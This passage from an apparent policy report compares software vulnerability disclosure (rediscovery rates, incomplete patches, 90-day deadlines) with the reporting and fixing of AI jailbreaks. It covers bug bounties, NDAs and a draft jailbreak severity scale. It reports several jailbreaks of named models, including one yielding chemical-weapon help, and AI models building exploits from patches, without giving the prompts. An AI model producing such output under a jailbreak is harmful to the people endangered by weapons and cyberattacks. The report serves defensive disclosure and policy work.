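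However, an average of 6.9 years doesn't strengthen the case for disclosure, because a longer wait makes silence more attractive in Rescorla's discounted formula. For disclosure to be worthwhile, secret attacks would have to do at least 21% as much damage as public ones at a discount rate of 3%, and 88% as much at 12%. Lifespans also varied widely, and a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half. Nothing that Ablon and Bogart measured about a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, reliably predicted whether it would last.

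Herr and colleagues point out that when researchers find the same flaw, their discoveries may not be fully independent, because researchers follow each other's work. Two well-known researchers had recently published several flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, and anyone following them could conclude that it was a good place to look for more. A published flaw can therefore lead people to related flaws even if its patch is perfect. Android's Stagefright flaws may be an example. After the first one was published in 2015, people found many related flaws that the original patch didn't fix, and sometimes two or more people found the same one.

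These studies support disclosure less strongly than most security professionals would probably expect. Old software does get safer, and flaws are rediscovered often enough that keeping them secret is risky. But in Rescorla's framework, whether disclosure is worthwhile still depends on how much harm follows publication (Cpub), and that has changed since 2005. He noted that more automatic patching would lower Cpub and make disclosure more attractive. Many programs now update themselves, while industrial equipment and medical devices often can't, so the same disclosure can help some users and harm others.

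### Patches that leave the flaw half open

Rescorla's model assumes that a patch removes a flaw completely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has found that many patches don't. The team studies zero-days that attackers have used, and for several years it counted how many were variants of publicly known flaws. A variant is a flaw closely related to an earlier one, often the same mistake reached by another route.

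| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| 2022, full year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The 2020 figures come from Stone (2021), *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, and those for early 2022 from Stone (2022). The count for all of 2022 is in Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*, which also reports that more than 20% of that year's zero-days were variants of ones attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. In those cases, the developer had already had one warning from a real attack.

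These shares are calculated only from successful attacks, so they leave out every patch that worked and don't measure how often patches fail. If a thousand patches in a year were complete and ten weren't, attackers would concentrate on the ten, and variants could still make up a large part of the year's zero-days. The numbers are also small, and some classifications are disputable. Stone doubts that attackers used one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox flaw, and included it only because Mozilla had listed it as exploited.

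The individual cases are more informative than the totals. Stone distinguishes a correct patch, which stops anyone from exploiting the reported flaw, from a comprehensive one, which applies the fix everywhere it is needed. In her experience, developers often block only the route used in the example they received. This leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker who understands it can look for another route.

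Between 2018 and 2020, a single group of attackers exploited four closely related flaws in the same old component of Internet Explorer, using the same method each time. In all four, the browser failed to keep track of an object it was still using. One of Microsoft's patches didn't fix even the flaw it was meant for, and the company issued another two months later. Because the attackers could reuse most of their earlier work, each new exploit probably took them much less effort than the first.

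A reasonable-looking patch can fail to fix a flaw, as one did in FreeType, a library that draws fonts. In 2014, a Project Zero researcher reported that the library could set aside too little memory for an image inside a font. The patch added a check to reject very large images. But the program shortened the numbers for width and height before the check, so a huge image could look small enough to pass. Attackers were using a flaw of this kind in 2020. The new patch checked the original numbers before the program shortened them.

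Other patches fail in simpler ways. In one iPhone component, developers checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers fixed a flaw in Apple's browser engine in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were using it by 2022. Developers can catch reintroduced flaws with little effort by keeping a test for every old flaw and running all the tests before each release.

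To avoid partial fixes, Stone recommends root-cause analysis, which means finding the underlying mistake before writing the patch. If a program crashes on a particular file, the quick fix is to reject files like it. With root-cause analysis, the developer might find that the program miscalculates the size of any file with a certain feature, and can then correct the calculation. The next step is to search the rest of the code for the same mistake, and most researchers who do this find more than one flaw. Stone also wants developers to show a planned patch to the person who reported the flaw, who may spot a way around it.

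The aim is to make attackers start over each time someone catches them. After a complete patch, they need to find a new flaw, learn a new part of the program and perhaps develop a new method of exploitation, whereas after an incomplete one they may need to change only a line or two. Stone acknowledges that thorough patches take time and staff, and that users need protection in the meantime, so fixing a flaw quickly can conflict with fixing it completely.

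### Removing a whole class of flaw

Even a comprehensive patch fixes only one mistake, whereas a developer can make a whole class of mistakes impossible, or at least very hard to exploit. Most of the zero-days Project Zero studied in 2020 relied on memory corruption, where an attacker gets a program to write to memory it shouldn't touch. In older languages such as C, the programmer has to prevent this. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for it automatically, and reject most of the dangerous code before the program runs.

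The best-known measurements come from Android, whose developers at Google began writing much of their new code in memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code as it was. They reported that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The drop in number is important because a share can also fall when other kinds of flaw become more common.

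Other improvements may explain part of the result, since there was no version of Android without the change to compare against. But the result fits well with the OpenBSD study. If developers stop adding a class of flaw and people keep finding the old ones, the number left should fall even if nobody rewrites the old code. Reducing that number through ordinary patching is harder because developers keep adding new flaws of the same kind.

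The other approach is to leave the flaws in place and add protections that make them harder to use. Xiao and colleagues, whose N-day study showed how quickly AI can build exploits from patches, recommend both approaches. Their example is hardware that keeps a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to, so that an attacker can't easily redirect the program. Unlike an ordinary patch, such a protection works against flaws that nobody has found yet.

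Better defences can also push attackers towards other targets. Google detected 69 exploited zero-days in 2021 and 41 in 2022, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. Google attributes part of the fall in browser zero-days to new defences in all the major browsers, but thinks these may also have led attackers to target other software. Many attackers were already moving to attacks that don't require the victim to click on anything, which usually exploit software other than browsers. Some didn't need a zero-day at all, because an already known flaw (an N-day) worked just as well. The number of exploited zero-days then rose again. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, count 97 for 2023, over 50% more than in 2022 but fewer than the record of 106 in 2021. Their totals can't be compared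 directly with the older ones, which put 2021 at only 69. All these totals depend on how many attacks people detect as well as how many happen, so neither the fall nor the rise reliably measures safety.

### What publication does to developers and attackers

People who find software flaws disagree about whether and when to publish them. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish everything immediately, so that users can protect themselves and developers are under pressure to act. Supporters of non-disclosure want to keep the details secret, either because publication helps attackers or because they want to use the flaws themselves, as intelligence agencies do. Most of the industry has adopted a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period.

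Rescorla left the pressure on developers out of his calculation because he knew of no good data on it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues later supplied some in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They found that disclosing a flaw's details made its developer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a developer had a constant 1% chance of releasing the patch each day, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. Open-source developers patched faster than others, and serious flaws were patched sooner.

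This is good evidence that publicity speeds up fixes, but it doesn't show that users end up safer, because attackers read the publications too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang examined records of attacks on decoy computers in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006). When a patch revealed a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, attacks fell after the patch. This makes sense if a patch for a secret flaw tells attackers something new, while a patch for a public one mainly removes targets.

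Bilge and Dumitraș measured the difference on a much larger scale in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They searched data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. They found 18, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

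That figure is the largest increase, not the typical one, but it supports Rescorla's assumption that public attacks far outnumber secret ones. However, the secret attacks lasted an average of 312 days, about ten times the one-month estimate he had cited, which counts against his argument. Secret attacks also tend to have carefully chosen targets, so counting attacks probably understates the damage they do. A dissident whose phone a government breaks into may suffer far more than thousands of people whose computers join a spam network. Cpriv is therefore very hard to compare with Cpub, and the case for disclosure depends heavily on that comparison.

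### From 45 days to 90

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between for researchers and developers since the late 1980s. The US government funded it after a worm disabled a large part of the early internet. A researcher can report a flaw to CERT/CC, which contacts the affected developers and publishes an advisory. This is especially useful when many companies use the same faulty code and the researcher can't contact them all. Since 2000, its normal policy has been to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that developers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't disclosed, so its involvement may prompt them to respond faster.

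When Project Zero started in 2014, it gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. A fixed deadline prevents a developer from delaying forever, but it can pass just before a patch is due. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk. Project Zero then added a grace period of up to 14 days for developers who had a patch almost ready.

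Under the policy Project Zero adopted in 2021, a developer still has 90 days to produce a patch. If the developer meets the deadline, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the developer gets only seven days. In 2025 the team also began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the report, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. This was mainly to alert companies that build the faulty code into their own products and have to pass the patch on.

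The risk of waiting 90 days depends on the rediscovery rate. CyberScoop cited RAND's figure of 0.87% in discussing the usual 90-day deadline. At that rate, fewer than one flaw in a hundred would become public through someone else's work while the developer prepared a patch. Herr and colleagues found much higher rates, with someone else reporting 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months of the first report. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month, so even a 30-day deadline would have left most of the risk in place.

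AI-written exploits are a bigger problem for the 30-day delay in publishing technical details after a patch than for the 90-day deadline. The deadline covers the time before a patch exists, and the models in the N-day study worked from patches. The 30-day delay helps only if attackers need the technical details, and Claude Mythos Preview built exploits for Firefox from the code changes alone. Xiao and colleagues conclude that monthly releases and slow, staged updates no longer offer enough protection, because both rely on experts needing weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

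AI would make 90 days too long if it also raised the rate of rediscovery before the patch. Herr and colleagues argued that when a testing tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too and find the same flaws. A popular AI model could have the same effect if thousands of people use it to search the same code. The 2017 estimates can't show whether it does, because they describe a time when people and simpler tools searched for flaws.

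A shorter deadline would also increase the risk of incomplete patches. Project Zero's cases suggest that developers in a hurry fix the example they received and miss the underlying mistake, and AI can help attackers study a partial patch as easily as a complete one. One way to reduce this risk would be to set a short deadline for blocking the reported attack and a longer one for fixing its cause, and to have the original reporter test both patches. Attackers could still learn from the first patch while the developer worked on the second, so this would make the most sense for flaws that attackers were already using or were likely to find soon.

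## Where the comparison between software patches and jailbreak fixes holds

Coordinated disclosure suits software partly because a good patch removes a flaw permanently, the number of remaining flaws may slowly fall, and there is usually one company to deal with. The main weakness of coordinated disclosure is that attackers can study a patch before everyone has installed it. Several of these assumptions fail for AI models, and they fail differently for hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, than for models whose weights anyone can download.

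### An early warning against borrowing from software

AI researchers were already using ideas from software disclosure in 2019. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, that February, the company held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

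*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the critics answered in the same terms. Rowan Zellers, whose team had built a fake-news generator called Grover to study the threat, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

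Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on facts about software. A developer can often patch a program within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw and is easy to distribute, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Misuse of AI often has no such remedy. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "flaw" was that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that people could misuse would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

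They accepted that some attackers, such as states, might reproduce the research independently, but argued that most potential attackers have less talent and computing power. Publication most helps people who can use knowledge they couldn't have discovered. For jailbreaks of a well-defended model, that could be a very large group, because copying a prompt takes almost no skill, even when finding it took an expert days.

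However, Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about tools that attackers use against the rest of society. A jailbreak is a weakness in a product, and the product's developer can often change it. Under their framework, which covers both whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread, a hosted model is therefore closer to software than GPT-2 was. Spreading a solution is much less of a problem for a hosted model than finding an effective one.

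Opinions differ on how unusual AI flaws are. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that established disclosure practice and AI security are diverging, and that AI agents will probably make this worse. CERT/CC sees more continuity between AI and other systems. It first listed the challenges of handling flaws in internet-connected devices, then recognised that many of them also apply to AI systems. It now treats them as general problems that affect different systems in different ways. AI companies also vary widely in whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

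The answer depends on which assumption is at stake and on where the model runs.

| Assumption from software | Hosted closed model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can inspect the fix | Mostly false | Partly true |
| Users install the fix late | False | True, and some never install it |
| The fix removes the flaw | Rarely true | Rarely true, and the developer has fewer ways to fix it |
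| The supply of flaws is limited | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| One company can deal with the flaw | Often false | Often false |

### What outsiders can see of a fix

Patch diffing requires both the old and new versions of a program, and outsiders have neither version of a hosted model. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that users of hosted services can't easily tell which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. So a hosted fix probably reveals much less than a software patch. This conclusion is inferred from how hosted services work, not from measurements of how much attackers learn when a safeguard changes.

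Rescorla said his case against disclosure would change if a developer could fix a flaw without revealing it. A fix to a hosted model comes close. If the fix reveals nothing and reaches everyone at once, the public attacks he called Cpub almost disappear, at least on that company's model. Reporting the flaw privately is then worthwhile even if attackers had only a small chance of finding it themselves.

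Companies do reveal some things by choice. Anthropic published a detailed list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow, which describes the policy but not how the classifiers work. Releasing the defence itself is riskier. Grover's developers found that machine-written articles that had already passed their detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this finding as a reason not to make such a detector freely available. A company that hosts its model can keep its classifiers private.

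This secrecy also affects honest researchers, who can't go back to the old version to prove that a jailbreak they reported worked or to measure how much the fix changed. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing, but everyone else still has to rely on what the company and the government choose to publish.

When a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can keep the old version and download the new one. Two versions of a model are harder to interpret than two versions of a program, because a model's behaviour comes from patterns learned from data, not from instructions a person wrote. An attacker who has the old version also has little reason to study the fix, since the old jailbreak still works on that version.

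### How quickly a fix reaches everyone

A hosted model has almost no patch gap because users don't have to install fixes. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its new classifier required no installation by users, but the company still needed time to build it, and the model was offline during that time. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government issued its order after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If a company keeps its model online while it works on a fix, the jailbreak stays usable until the fix is ready.

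Ordinary software often does much worse, even before users have a patch to install. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them to its maintainers. By 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. That share may understate how many flaws get patched, because some reports were probably recent and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Even so, reports of software flaws do not always lead promptly to patches.

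The developer of a downloadable model can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. This makes downloaded weights more like the locks in another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that no simple measure short of replacing the master-key system fully prevented this. The owners would have had to replace their locks one building at a time.

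The incentives to install a fix are also worse than with locks or software. The owner of a building wants a safe lock, and the owner of a computer is usually the person whom an unpatched flaw endangers. But when someone wants to misuse a downloaded model, the attacker decides whether to install the fix. This problem is specific to jailbreaks, since with prompt injection the user is the victim and has good reason to update.

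### Whether a fix removes the flaw

A program that rejects negative ages rejects them every time. A retrained classifier usually only makes an attack less likely to work, so someone who can keep trying may still get through. (This may matter less for the jailbreak that Anthropic fixed in Fable 5, because the company says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.)

*Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found the same problem in machine learning generally. Patches often close the hole only partly, and they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations, meaning other ways to limit the harm, over patches. For jailbreaks, the loss of performance is mostly over-refusal, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment. A software patch can break things too, but a check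 for negative ages doesn't normally reject valid ones.

It is also harder to establish that a machine-learning model has a flaw than that conventional software does. Cattell and colleagues argue that these models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, because everyone expects them to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable, and a jailbreak report is more like the second kind. Proving that a jailbreak works, or that a fix has stopped it, still takes repeated tests and statistics. Cattell and colleagues propose an automated process for checking reports and an independent panel to settle disputes.

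Existing catalogues of software vulnerabilities handle such cases inconsistently. Researchers found a way past a machine-learning malware detector made by Cylance. CERT/CC published a note about the bypass, but it never got an entry in the CVE catalogue.

Anthropic says in a footnote to its account of Fable 5's return that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The claim about patching fits the evidence well, but how hard jailbreaks are to find depends on the model. FAR.AI's random search easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but found none for Fable 5.

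Google told researchers that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims have some support, since Rapid Response did well against prepared variants but most published defences failed against adaptive attackers. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak's rating can rise if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. But a slow repair isn't a good reason to refuse reports. Software developers also often block the reported route first and find the underlying mistake later, and they need the report for both.

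When a model's weights can be downloaded, the fix has to be in the model itself. This rules out separate classifiers, the kind of fix that has done best in adaptive tests.

### How many jailbreaks are left

Fixing flaws one at a time makes the most sense if the number remaining can fall, as it seems to have done slowly in OpenBSD. CNAS argues that jailbreaks will never run out, because a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and no model generalizes perfectly from them. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

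These are reasons to think that the number of jailbreaks won't reach zero, but they don't rule out a fall. CNAS itself cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as evidence that good defences can make jailbreaks rare. But according to CNAS, UK AISI broke GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, with a universal jailbreak within six hours of testing in April 2026, and its later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced more in every round. These results don't suggest that jailbreaks are becoming scarcer, but they also can't show how many jailbreaks earlier fixes had removed, because each new model is partly a new target and the testers' methods had improved.

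A large supply of flaws seems to support opposite conclusions about disclosure. Rescorla argued that attackers would rarely find a flaw that someone else had already found, so publishing it would do unnecessary harm. Shevlane and Dafoe use the constant supply of software flaws to argue for disclosure, because it makes flaws easier for attackers to find on their own. The two arguments are compatible if we distinguish finding a particular flaw from finding any flaw. When flaws are plentiful, an attacker who doesn't know about one can easily find another, so publishing or fixing a single flaw makes little difference to what the attacker can do.

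Publishing one jailbreak therefore does little harm, and fixing it little good, if the model is weakly defended. Both effects are large for a well-defended model, because publication saves other attackers a long search and a fix forces them to start one. So the case for keeping a jailbreak private until there is a fix gets stronger as safeguards improve. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique the highest score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

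### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

Software companies also share flaws, usually because they use the same code, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can then look for products that contain it. But jailbreaks can carry over between models with no code in common. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Ruth Appel explains that a flaw in one AI system may also exist in others with similar training data or a similar architecture. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. A coordinator can't use a list of components to work out which companies to warn, so someone has to test the jailbreak on each model. CNAS wants US government agencies to do this for every reported jailbreak and its variants.

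The timing of publication then depends on every affected company. Suppose that someone publishes a jailbreak on day t₀, that company j's fix takes effect on day tⱼ, and that the published jailbreak causes harm hⱼ per day through that company's model until then. The total harm from publication is roughly

h₁ × max(0, t₁ − t₀) + h₂ × max(0, t₂ − t₀) + …

Suppose three companies fix the same jailbreak on days 3, 10 and 40. If the first company publishes the details on day 4, its own model is already fixed, but the second company's model stays exposed for 6 days and the third's for 36. The formula may understate the harm, because attackers can move to whichever model is still unfixed. Waiting until day 40 to publish would avoid this exposure, but without public pressure the third company might take longer to fix its model, as software developers did in Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' study.

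Telling all three companies on the first day would be better than either choice, but the existing system makes this difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and found that recipients rarely share reports with others who are affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties leave it unclear whether a researcher may report the same jailbreak to another company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

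Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool that can send one standardised report to several developers and coordinators. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go to CERT/CC, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This gives AI developers the kind of intermediary that software companies have long had, although it only works if the developers respond.

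Coordinating disclosure doesn't protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Those copies stay unpatched, so delaying publication of a jailbreak for longer doesn't make them safer. If such a model is capable enough to do serious damage, the remaining defences are outside the model. For instance, CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak enables many more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government could help protect the likely targets.

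## How jailbreaks are reported and published, and what the evidence implies

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak would ideally tell every affected company, give them time to fix it, and then publish enough for others to check the fix. In late 2026 this is rarely possible, because many AI companies don't accept jailbreak reports, and the programmes that pay for them require researchers to keep their findings confidential.

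### What companies will accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, from model developers to makers of chatbots and data tools. They found that 96 of the companies (36%) had no public channel for reporting security flaws of any kind.

Piao and colleagues' 27% figure for jailbreaks is based on only 11 companies. Of the 264 companies in the study, 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies and 11 mentioned jailbreaks. Three of those 11 accepted jailbreak reports and eight ruled them out. About 1% of all the companies therefore explicitly accepted jailbreaks, and one policy change among the 11 would move the 27% by nine percentage points. Some of the other 253 companies may accept jailbreaks under general terms, and Piao and colleagues couldn't see the scope of ten private programmes.

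Companies were more willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, and 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense for a security programme meant to protect users from each other, but most of the people at risk from a weapons jailbreak aren't using the model.

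Google also wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible, and Meta excluded some AI flaws because nobody can reproduce them consistently. Meta's objection is easier to answer, because a company could set a minimum success rate for jailbreaks. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March does this for prompt injections, which qualify if they work at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but it may reward other flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Requiring a discrete fix filters out the flaws that are hardest to fix, which the company still needs to know about.

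Google's alternative is to let users report problems inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't describe the method behind it and gets no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, gives an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He had no way to find out whether anyone had read the report or acted on it.

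Companies may also have a legal reason not to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help people sue the developer for negligence. If so, a company might prefer not to acknowledge a report it can't act on quickly.

### Confidential bounties and an open programme

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks related to weapons and require a non-disclosure agreement.

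OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Participants had to sign an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA requirement.

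Anthropic's programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Testing safeguards before release is sensible because fixes then don't disrupt users. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

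Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the model's suspension, is much more open. The table compares the three, with the cyber programme's terms taken from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | What researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nothing that the NDA covers |
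| Anthropic, CBRN weapons | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 (2025 terms) | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |

Researchers therefore have to choose between being paid and being free to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between Anthropic's two programmes reflects outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, because the US government had just forced the company to defend its cyber safeguards. That may explain the timing, but there is also a good reason to treat weapons differently. A software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model found, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. This justifies strict secrecy about the model's answers, but it's a much weaker reason to stop researchers from ever saying that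 a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak safely. Anthropic's general security policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives an email address for reporting them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives another address, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has offered a form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats. The main shortcoming of these routes is their lack of clear terms. In the security policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to take no legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but it isn't clear that either promise covers someone who emails a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are out of scope.

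Disclosure policies differ in what they mean by "coordinate". In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The policy refers researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Unlike Project Zero's policy, it sets no date of its own after which they can publish without permission.

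### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Companies and governments also need to agree on which jailbreaks are serious. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this, and in July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The company is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
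| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work remains for someone who has the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
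| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores add up:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total puts the jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

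Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. Finding it today would give them none, because every scanner already detects it. SecurityBrief UK notes that this change in what other tools can do matters for judging whether a jailbreak creates any new risk.

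Because of the discoverability axis, posting a privately reported jailbreak online raises its total, even though the technique and the model haven't changed. The higher total is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, since thousands of people can now copy the prompt.

However, it could encourage researchers to publish jailbreaks. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds, and promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak. A researcher whose private report gets a low score and a slow response could raise the score by publishing. One way to avoid this would be to score each jailbreak twice, once as it is now and once as if it were public, and to base the deadline for fixing it on the higher score.

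The zero for confidential reports also assumes that nobody else knows the technique. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of software flaws, which shows that this assumption can be wrong for software. Jailbreaks may be rediscovered more or less often than software flaws, but others were looking for them in Fable 5. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the company, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, had 11 working jailbreaks when the Amazon finding became public. This claim comes from a business that sells this kind of testing, and all 11 may have been minor.

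Capability gain has a different problem, because it compares the jailbroken model with other models as well as with scanners. A jailbreak of one company's model scores lower if a competitor's poorly protected model can do the same thing. This correctly measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, but if every company reasons this way, each can use another's weak safeguards as a reason not to act. The Amazon technique would probably score low on this axis, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. A low score would support Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor, and Anthropic also designed the scale.

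The scale doesn't directly measure whether a fix for a jailbreak would also stop its variants. Assessors can raise a jailbreak's level if it will take a long time to patch, which partly accounts for this, but a jailbreak with an easy fix and fifty easy variants could still get a low rating. The scale also covers only cyber misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but want standards bodies to turn such efforts into a single standard that no company controls.

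### Proposals for a better system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers including Longpre and Klyman, proposed borrowing three practices from software security. Researchers would submit standardized flaw reports, developers would set up programmes to receive them, and developers would offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The promise matters because testing for jailbreaks usually breaks a company's terms of use. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of policies from companies that mention AI flaws already included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of policies from other companies.

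The proposed flaw report lists the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the problem, and the developer policies it violates. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend adding statistics on how often the harmful output appears. For jailbreaks, these statistics would make it much easier to compare a model before and after a fix, if the report also gives the number of tries and who or what judged the outputs.

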